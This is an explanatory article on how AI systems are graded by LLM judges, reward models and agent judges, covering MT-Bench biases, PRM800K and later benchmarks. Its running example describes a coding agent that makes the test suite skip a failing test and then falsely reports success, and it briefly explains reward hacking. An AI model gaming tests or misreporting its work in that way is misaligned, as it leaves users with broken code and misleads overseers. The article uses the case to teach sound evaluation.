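# Process reward models, LLM judges and agent judges in AI evaluation

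## What a judge is given and what it returns

AI developers now use AI systems to do much of the grading of other AI systems. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question or carries out a task, and a second model, called a judge, scores the result. Developers use the scores to compare systems, to pick the best of several attempts, to filter training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A judge trained specifically to output scores is usually called a reward model or verifier.

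Judges are used where older grading methods fall short. Human graders are slow and expensive. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a text shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that they do badly on open-ended work. A rule-based check, meaning ordinary code that tests a fixed condition, gives a clear pass or fail, but someone must be able to write down the condition in advance. Many such checks also return a verdict only at the end of the work, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. An LLM can grade almost anything that a person can describe in words, but how far to trust the grade depends a good deal on what the judge was given.

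### One bug fix, four things to grade

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an LLM that works through tools such as a file editor and a command line, to fix a date parser that crashes on 29 February and report back. The agent reads the parser, reasons about leap years, edits two files, runs the test suite and reports, "Fixed. The test suite passes." But one of the edits made the test suite skip the failing test, and the parser still crashes.

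The final message looks fine and gives no sign of the skipped test. The reasoning trace, the written steps the model produced before its answer, may also look fine, since every line of its diagnosis about leap years could be correct.

The trajectory is the full record of the run. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, writes it as a sequence $(u, z_0, a_0, o_0, z_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots)$, where $u$ is the user's request and each step consists of some reasoning $z$, an action $a$ and the resulting observation $o$. In the bug fix, one action is the edit to the test file and one observation is the line "41 passed, 1 skipped", so a careful reader of the trajectory could catch the problem.

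The last thing a judge may be given is the final state, the condition of the files when the agent stops. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating agents distinguishes the final state from the record of the run, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's closing message may say the flight is booked, but the agent succeeds only if the reservation exists. Here the equivalent check is to run the parser on 29 February and see that it crashes.

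Anthropic calls the final state the "outcome", which can be confusing because the reward-model literature uses "outcome" for the correctness of a final answer. The difference hardly matters on a maths problem, where the answer is the only result, but it matters a lot when an agent leaves a repository broken but reports success.

### Two questions inside one "progression"

Accounts of the field often describe a progression from simple judges to sophisticated ones. For example, the first version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces an evolution from LLM judges to agent judges, in which judging moves from one global score to fine-grained scores and from intuition to execution. It sorts agent judges into three stages. "Procedural" judges follow a fixed workflow, "reactive" judges choose their next move based on intermediate results, and "self-evolving" judges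 revise their own criteria.

Those last two changes, finer scores and execution, are independent. Finer scores depend on whether the judge looks at an answer, reasoning steps, actions or a final state. Execution concerns what the judge may do, since some judges only read and score, some reason at length first, and others can act. A model can score every line of a proof without running anything, and an agent can run a single test and return only a pass or fail.

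These kinds of judge also did not develop in successive stages. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) trained models to score individual steps the year before MT-Bench, the benchmark that popularised LLM judges of finished answers. Work on models that score steps without tools was still appearing in 2026, well after the first agent judges.

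The table shows what each of the main kinds of judge is given and what it returns. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

| What the judge grades | Reads and scores | Reasons in writing, then scores | Acts, then scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | ORM | LLM judge | Agent judge that runs submitted code or looks up a source |
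| Reasoning steps | PRM | PRM that writes a critique first | PRM that runs code to test a step |
| Trajectory | PRM trained on agents' runs | LLM judge with the log | Agent judge that repeats a command from the log |
| Final state | Needs a copy of the files | LLM judge with a copy of the files | Agent judge that opens the files or queries the database |

The rows show what the score covers, which can be less than what the judge reads. An ORM normally reads the entire solution, including the steps, but returns one number for the whole. Some judges also fit more than one cell. Liu and colleagues describe GenPRM, a step-level model that reasons in prose and executes code as it grades. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning, then labels each step and the whole solution, although its training rewards only the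 whole-solution label.

Judges further to the right in the table are not always more accurate. The revised survey by You and colleagues compares five agentic judges with three reward models that reason but use no tools. On RM-Bench, a set of paired responses with subtle errors, TIR-Judge, which runs code while judging, scored 83.7% against 73.9% for the best tool-free model. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, it scored 66.7% against 67.7%, and the other four agentic judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%, close to chance. The comparison is rough because the underlying models differ. It also uses fixed pairs of texts, which often leave a judge little else to inspect, unlike a repository where a test may have been skipped.

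### Definitions

Take a problem $p$, reasoning steps $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ and a final answer $y$. In the notation of Bista (2026), whose textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers both kinds of reward, slightly adapted here, the outcome reward is

$$R_{\text{out}}(p, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the process reward adds up a score for every step, each judged in the light of the steps before it:

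$$R_{\text{proc}}(p, z_{1:n}, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(p, z_{1:t}).$$

The verifier in the first formula may be a few lines of code that compare $y$ with a known answer. Where no such code exists, an ORM estimates the reward. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an ORM is formally a PRM that treats the whole solution as a single step.

Summing is one way to combine a PRM's step scores, and the choice of method can change which solution ranks higher. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and gives each of another solution's six steps 0.5. The second solution wins by sum (3.0 to 2.8), but the first wins by mean (0.7 to 0.5), despite its broken third step. The second wins again by lowest step score (0.5 to 0.1), which *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends for training.

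A step's score is also ambiguous in a second way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it to mean whether the step is correct, while other researchers use it to mean the step's value, which is the chance that a solution that has got this far will end in the right answer. The two can easily differ. An agent might misname the cause of a bug in its first step but nearly always recover later, so the step is incorrect but has high value. If the agent cannot solve a problem, even a correct first step has almost no value. Value can be labelled automatically. If the model continues from a step eight times and succeeds six times, the step gets a score of 0.75, called a Monte Carlo step label. Labelling correctness usually requires a person. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step before it correct and everything from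 it onwards incorrect.

An LLM judge, in the fixed-context form that You and colleagues define, is a function of two inputs:

$$\hat{v} = J(x, C).$$

Here $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ is any context supplied with it (a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples) and $\hat{v}$ is the verdict. Li and colleagues classify these judges by whether they take one candidate, a pair or a longer list, and by whether they return a score, a ranking or a selection. In every case, the judge's only evidence is $x$ and $C$. If $x$ is the final message from the bug fix and $C$ is the user's request, the judge cannot discover the skipped test by reasoning and can only estimate how often messages like that one are true.

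An agent judge replaces the single function with a loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{v} = g(s_T).$$

The state $s_t$ holds the work, the context and everything found so far. The judge's policy $\pi$ uses the state to pick a check $a_t$, which returns an observation $o_t$, and the update $u$ adds that observation to the state. When checking stops, at $T$, the function $g$ turns the state into a verdict. For the bug fix, the judge might first list the changed files. The list includes a test file, so the judge opens it next and finds the skip instruction. The judge then runs the parser on 29 February, the parser crashes, and the verdict is a fail.

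You et al. distinguish agent judges from other judges by how they use intermediate results. Longer reasoning in one pass doesn't qualify, nor does a vote among judges that each score the whole work independently. A fixed sequence of tests qualifies if the verdict uses the test results, and so does a debate in which one judge revises its view after reading another's critique. Including debate seems broad for present purposes, since two judges who have read the same log can debate without learning anything new about the repository. The narrower sense, in which an agent judge opens files, runs code or queries a database, is the one that matters for checking whether the work was done.

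The table omits rule-based checks because they involve no model, but they can inspect anything in its rows. Bista describes the standard reward for code as the share of unit tests passed and warns that incomplete tests can be gamed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes small, fast tests of an agent's intermediate steps, such as which tool it called or which file it changed. A rule that fails any run that edits the test files would have caught the false report above at almost no cost.

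### Testing the judge

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels that they treat as correct. These labels come from human experts or rule-based checks. For a step-level judge, the label is often the position of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions.

Human labels also contain errors. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their annotations because the annotators agreed too little with others or the problem was ambiguous. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested judges on coding agents' work, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts before the group reached a consensus through discussion. Labels like these may be too noisy to distinguish a judge that matches them 90% of the time from a better one.

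The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label. It is misleading when nearly all the work fails, which is common on hard tasks. For example, if 5 of 100 attempted bug fixes work, a judge that rejects everything without looking has an agreement rate of 95%. A judge that accepts 4 of the 5 working fixes and 6 of the 95 broken ones has a rate of 93%.

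| | Rejects everything | Looks at the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 93% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1, counting working fixes | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1, counting broken fixes | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of accepted fixes that really work (4 of 10), and recall is the share of working fixes that the judge accepts (4 of 5). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. The useless judge scores higher on agreement but lower on F1 for working fixes, the rare class. In the last row, which gives F1 for spotting broken fixes, the useless judge scores higher again. A reported F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class it refers to.

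Real judges show the same effect. Zhuge and colleagues warn that an LLM judge reached 84.15% agreement on one coding agent largely because that agent seldom met a requirement, so "no" was nearly always right. In *Auto-Eval Judge* (2025), several versions of a judge reliably rejected bad work but, in one test, recognised none of the successes. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.959 for its judge of an agent's plan quality and 0.720 for its judge of logical consistency, yet their F1 scores for finding errors are nearly equal, at 0.647 and 0.655.

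A judge can also be tested by how well it works in use. The simplest such test is best-of-N selection, which generates N solutions to a problem, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and measures how often that solution is right. Liu and colleagues caution that accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well a judge does at this, or as a source of reward in training. Training is the harder test because the model being trained changes in response to the judge and may reward hack, which means raising its score without doing the task better. If the judge of the bug fix reads only final messages, training will strengthen whatever makes a message convincing, and "The test suite passes" will earn the same reward whether or not the test was skipped.

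## MT-Bench and the grading of finished answers

LLM judges that read only the finished answer became popular in 2023 through Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The paper addressed a problem with standard exams, which barely separated chatbots trained on conversations from the raw models they were built on, even though people strongly preferred the chatbots. LLaMA-13B, a raw model, scored 47.0 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on users' shared conversations, scored 52.1. But when a user asked for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated the phrase "increasing the money supply" in three combinations, while Vicuna wrote a readable answer about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

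### Eighty questions and thirty thousand votes

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, asks for $f(2)$, and then asks for an $x$ where $f(x) = 0$. (The first answer is 0, so a model that gets it right has already solved the second part.)

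Chatbot Arena uses whatever visitors to its website type instead of a fixed set of questions. Two unnamed models reply to each visitor, who votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

Zheng and colleagues then used LLMs as judges in place of the voters. In the pairwise version, the judge reads the question and both answers, writes a short explanation and picks A, B or a tie. In the single-answer version, it reads one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Both prompts list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as qualities to consider, without weighting them. The number of calls to the judge grows quickly in pairwise judging as models are added. Six models make 15 pairings, so judging both turns of all 80 questions, with the answers in both orders, takes 4,800 calls. Single-answer grading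 of the same models takes 960.

For comparison, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The team also sampled 3,000 votes from the Arena. The table gives the agreement rates, which use the first turn of each MT-Bench question.

| Who agrees with whom | All votes | Without ties and inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
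| MT-Bench: two people | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 (single-answer) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Arena: GPT-4 (pairwise) and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 (pairwise) and a voter | 54% | 83% |
| Arena: Claude (pairwise) and a voter | 53% | 84% |

The best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This comparison leaves out about a third of the votes. With those votes included, the two rates are nearly equal, at 66% and 63% on the first turn and 66% and 67% on the second. Leaving votes out also makes weak judges look better. GPT-3.5 looks almost as good as GPT-4 in the right-hand column partly because far more of its verdicts were ties or inconsistent, and so weren't counted.

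A machine judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it sides with the majority. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. For $p = 0.9$, those probabilities are 82% and 90%. If people vote independently, the 81% agreement between them implies that even a judge that always sided with the majority could average no more than about 89%, so GPT-4's 85% was close to the maximum.

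How often an LLM judge agrees with people depends on which models it compares. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly always when one was far better. Their models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

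When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but it could equally mean that fluent explanations are persuasive.

All of these figures measure how closely the judge matches human preference on text it can read in full. An experiment in the same paper shows that preference can differ greatly from ability. Fine-tuning the small model LLaMA-7B on just 3,000 good conversations mostly taught it a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Using 77 times as much text raised MMLU to 47.1 and left MT-Bench almost unchanged at 6.00.

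### Biases, and how to catch them

Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and then asked each judge to compare every pair in both orders. Converted from percentages into counts, the results for two of the judges were:

| Over the two orderings, the judge... | GPT-4 | Claude-v1 |
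|---|---|---|
| reached the same verdict | 52 | 19 |
| leaned towards whichever answer came first | 24 | 60 |
| leaned towards whichever answer came second | 4 | 0 |
| gave an unusable reply | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a developer skips the swap and always puts the new model's answer first. If the two models are equally good and GPT-4's 52 consistent verdicts split evenly, the new model gets 26 points from those and another 24 from verdicts that favor whichever answer comes first. It scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and looks clearly better than the old model.

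The judge's explanation can be convincing on its own, so a reader who sees only one can't tell that the order of the answers affected the verdict. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when it came first and Vicuna's when the order was reversed. Both times it said the preferred answer covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code and language in GPT-3.5's answer, and forms of address and eye contact in Vicuna's.

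The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins twice, and otherwise a tie. This doubles the cost. Shuffling the order at random is cheaper, and the bias evens out over a large benchmark, but the order may still have affected any single verdict. Adding three worked examples of good judging to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive, and the researchers warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

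The swap test can't detect verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order. A test for this bias is to pad an answer without adding information and see whether its grade improves. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 did so twice. The standard prompt told the judges to ignore length, but it also told them to value depth and level of detail, which probably weakened that instruction.

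A common remedy for vague instructions like these is a rubric, a written list of what should count and how much. Some developers have built judge models around rubrics, and *FairJudge* (2026) cites Prometheus (2023) as an example. The research-proposal results below suggest that rubrics can help a good deal, but judges do not always follow them.

Self-preference bias is the hardest of the three to establish. The simplest method compares a model's win rate when it is the judge with its win rate when people judge. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the effect was real. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which there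 is no easy way to do.

To reduce self-preference, developers can replace the single judge with a panel of models from different families, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) does. A panel dilutes any one member's preference for its own writing, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the members share, such as the preference for the first answer that all three judges showed in the 2023 tests. Checking whether a panel works is also difficult. One of the tests in *Replacing Judges with Juries* uses Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth, so a bias that the panel shares with Arena voters, such as a preference for confident prose, would make the panel look more accurate.

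Reference answers address a different failure, in which the answers under review mislead the judge. One question in the MT-Bench paper asks for the total price of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. GPT-4 got the right total, \$280, when asked directly. As a judge, it read one answer of \$115 and another of \$295, listed the correct subtotals of \$100, \$90 and \$90, added them up to \$295 and judged the second answer correct. Over ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6, though extra reasoning does not help every judge on every task. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference cut it to 3. The reference helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the mistakes in the answers under review.

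### Preferred answers and correct ones

In the opening example of the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 missed an error in Vicuna's answer about bond purchases. The answer's first example says that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds and drives up demand for them, mortgage and car-loan rates may go up, but central banks buy bonds to push rates down. GPT-4 called the answer "relevant and accurate". It was still right to prefer Vicuna's answer, since LLaMA's was far worse, but a judge can pick the better of two answers without noticing that it contains an error.

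*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers written by the same model, one objectively correct and one incorrect, so style offers few clues about which is which. One of the judges it tested uses the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built on 500 difficult Chatbot Arena questions. The prompt has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Arena-Hard's developers found that the benchmark tracked Arena votes better than other common automated benchmarks did. But on JudgeBench, GPT-4o using the same prompt picked the correct answer only 56.6% of the time, where guessing gets 50%.

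| JudgeBench category | GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 54.1% |
| Maths | 75.0% |
| Coding | 59.5% |
| Overall | 56.6% |

The two results differ in what they measure, since one concerns preference and the other correctness, and in how much individual mistakes count. A benchmark such as Arena-Hard averages hundreds of verdicts to rank whole models, so many mistakes cancel out, whereas JudgeBench counts every one. A developer can therefore use a judge that is often wrong about particular answers to predict which of two chatbots people will prefer, but not to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model in training.

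Later judges have scored higher on the benchmark, but the best in You and colleagues' comparison reached only 67.7%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025. On most of its questions, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. It covers areas including factual accuracy, maths, safety and following precise instructions. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

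### Judging research proposals in 2026

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested LLM judges on proposals for AI safety research, which, unlike maths problems, have no answers to check against. They chose proposals because, if AI systems are to do much of this research, something has to decide which projects are worth starting, and a bad choice can waste months.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation never tried. Ten people with between six months and four years of experience in the field then scored them from 1 to 5. Four people first scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

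Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Among revised scores given with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside the original discussion were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the human estimate. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

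| Judge | Accuracy on the 92 pairs |
|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Lowest-scoring model | about 41% |

Fable 5 was the only model that beat chance by more than the margin of error, and it did so narrowly. With 92 pairs, that margin is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

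Position bias appeared again. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues used the standard remedy of averaging over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to perform worse, since averaging removes the order effect without improving a model's underlying judgment.

The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. This seems to account for much of Fable 5's shortfall. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The rubric still helped Fable 5, which scored 46% without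 any guidance and 60% with the rubric. Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the rubric raised Kimi K3's score to 66% but lowered Opus 5's. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked.

How badly this reflects on LLM judges depends on how one interprets the 77%. That figure is for people judging pairs chosen because someone felt sure about them, after a discussion that the models did not get. In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, the author who replied to readers accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers who had talked. Another commenter calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The objection seems to me to identify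 a real limit of the human labels, but it does not explain why the models failed to predict them.

A low score on TASTE also does not show that models are bad at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design by results instead of opinions. A model plans experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert on that task. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, needed an estimated 2.3 times less computing than the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Planning experiments and revising the plan as results come in is a different task from ranking proposals without seeing any results.

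### When one reading is enough

A judge can soundly grade a finished answer in one reading if the text contains everything needed to reach a verdict and the judge knows the subject well enough. A travel post about Hawaii usually meets both conditions. The follow-up task, which requires every sentence to start with A, also meets them, but a line of code can check that rule with less computation and without missing any sentences.

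The first condition fails for the bug fix with the skipped test because the evidence is in the repository, not in the answer. AJ-Bench tests judges that can look for such evidence themselves. The condition also fails, though less obviously, for a research proposal, because the proposal doesn't establish whether the experiment would work.

A developer can test a judge's competence by giving it the questions without any candidate answers and counting how many it gets right, then having it grade a sample of answer pairs with known verdicts. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and some of the wrong answers should be padded out. The sample should come from the same subject as the real work, because a judge's accuracy can vary between subjects. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 75% on maths but only 51% on knowledge, no better than guessing, even though it saw both answers in full.

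## PRM800K and the grading of reasoning steps

A solution to a maths problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and checking only the answer won't catch this. Uesato and colleagues measured how often it happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They compared models trained on outcome feedback with models trained on process feedback.

### Right answers, wrong steps

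The DeepMind team reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems for which the model gives the wrong number. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The second rate leaves out wrong answers because code can already filter those, but a student who gets a correct answer has no warning that the explanation is faulty.

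In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

In the table, each version of the same 70-billion-parameter model writes 96 solutions to each problem. The outcome-trained version learned from whether its own answers were right, with only five worked examples in its prompt. The process-trained version learned to imitate the thousands of worked solutions that come with the dataset. A majority vote takes the most common answer among the 96.

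| Training | Method for picking a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training differ by about one point in final-answer error and by more than eight in reasoning error. The annotators' labels were noisy, but the same kind of training has the lower reasoning error under either way of counting wrong steps. The reasoning errors are 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators say so, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator's objection is enough.

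Final answers took one to four tokens of labelling per question, while worked solutions took hundreds. A developer who needed only the final answer therefore had little reason to collect process feedback.

The ORM and the PRM also performed almost equally well, even though the ORM was never trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions at each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer internally. The PRM also had little chance to outperform the ORM, because it started as a copy of the ORM and then trained on just 1,560 labelled solutions.

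Reinforcement learning also showed little difference between the ORM and the PRM. Starting from the model trained on worked solutions, training with ORM rewards brought final-answer error to 12.7% and reasoning error to 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for PRM rewards. These results gave little reason to pay people to label individual steps.

### 800,000 labels

OpenAI revisited the question in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea, and it let the researchers decide later how to treat them.

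Labellers' time was the main expense, and a PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake. The researchers therefore chose mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, their term for solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Several times during the project, the researchers retrained the PRM on the labels collected so far and used the new version to choose the next batch.

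The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released it with the instructions for labellers. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data. It kept the other 500 for testing, and researchers now widely use them under the name MATH-500.

The PRM is a language model that reads a solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts the step's label $\ell_t$ as a single token. Training minimises

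$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log q_\theta(\ell_t \mid p, z_{1:t}),$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability the PRM gives to the human label and $m$ is the first incorrect step, or the last step if there is none. Stopping at the first mistake keeps the comparison with an ORM simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, namely that every step is right. For a ten-step solution that goes wrong at step seven, the ORM learns only that the solution is wrong, while the PRM also learns that the first six steps were fine and the seventh was not.

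Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by best-of-N selection, with up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems.

| Method for picking a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems out of 500. The lead grew as N increased, which matters because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a judge might rate as correct. But a problem counted as solved if the chosen solution had the right final answer, even if its steps were wrong. The results therefore show that step labels help find right answers, whereas the 2022 study found little benefit, but they don't show how often the chosen solutions contained bad reasoning.

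### A fairer comparison

The two reward models were trained on very different data. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. This set was roughly ten times larger than PRM800K and did not overlap with it. The PRM trained on fewer solutions, but the team had picked them to expose its mistakes. Training the ORM on PRM800K instead would have caused another problem, since most of those solutions end in wrong answers. The team also tried training the ORM on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions, which did not improve it.

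The ORM's labels had a flaw too. They came from an automatic check of the final answer, so a solution like the one about face masks would count as a correct example.

Separating these effects with human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM as the labeller for much smaller models. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three series of reward models on identical solutions:

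| Reward model | Label | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Each step | Large PRM |
| ORM | Whole solution | Large PRM |
| ORM | Whole solution | Check of the final answer |

The small PRM picked the right solution out of 500 more often than either ORM, at every size of training set. The test checked answers automatically, so the small PRM could not have won simply by copying the large one's mistakes. The ORM trained on the large PRM's labels also clearly beat the one trained on labels from the answer check, so part of the ORM's weakness in the main experiment came from solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The rest of the gap between the PRM and the ORM came from the PRM's labels, which show where a solution fails.

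The team also used the small models to test the labelling strategy. Labels on convincing solutions were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random. Repeatedly retraining the model that chose the solutions, as the team had done for PRM800K, was unstable at this scale and did not improve the results further.

On 234 questions from recent school exams and maths competitions, with 100 solutions to each, the large PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM's lead over majority voting came entirely from the competition questions. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, it scored below majority voting, while the PRM scored above it on all three.

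PRMs did less well in later tests. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that PRMs usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary LLMs prompted to critique a solution step by step. Developers also found ways to label steps without people, and some replaced step rewards with reinforcement learning on final answers. The 2023 numbers are best read as results for GPT-4-era models on one dataset. The comparison on identical training solutions has held up better because it isolates what step labels add.

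### From step scores to one score

Besides the sum and the mean, common rules for combining step scores $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ are

$$S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\min} = \min_t s_t, \qquad S_{\text{last}} = s_T.$$

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so it doesn't reflect how small doubts add up across steps. Using only the last score makes sense when each score already accounts for all the earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues' labels produce scores of that kind, and multiplying those scores would count an early doubt several times.

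Suppose solution A is clean apart from one doubtful step in the middle, and every step of solution B is slightly doubtful.

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 | **0.49** | 0.60 | **0.95** |
| Solution B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.44 | **0.85** | 0.85 |

A wins by product and by last step, and B wins by minimum.

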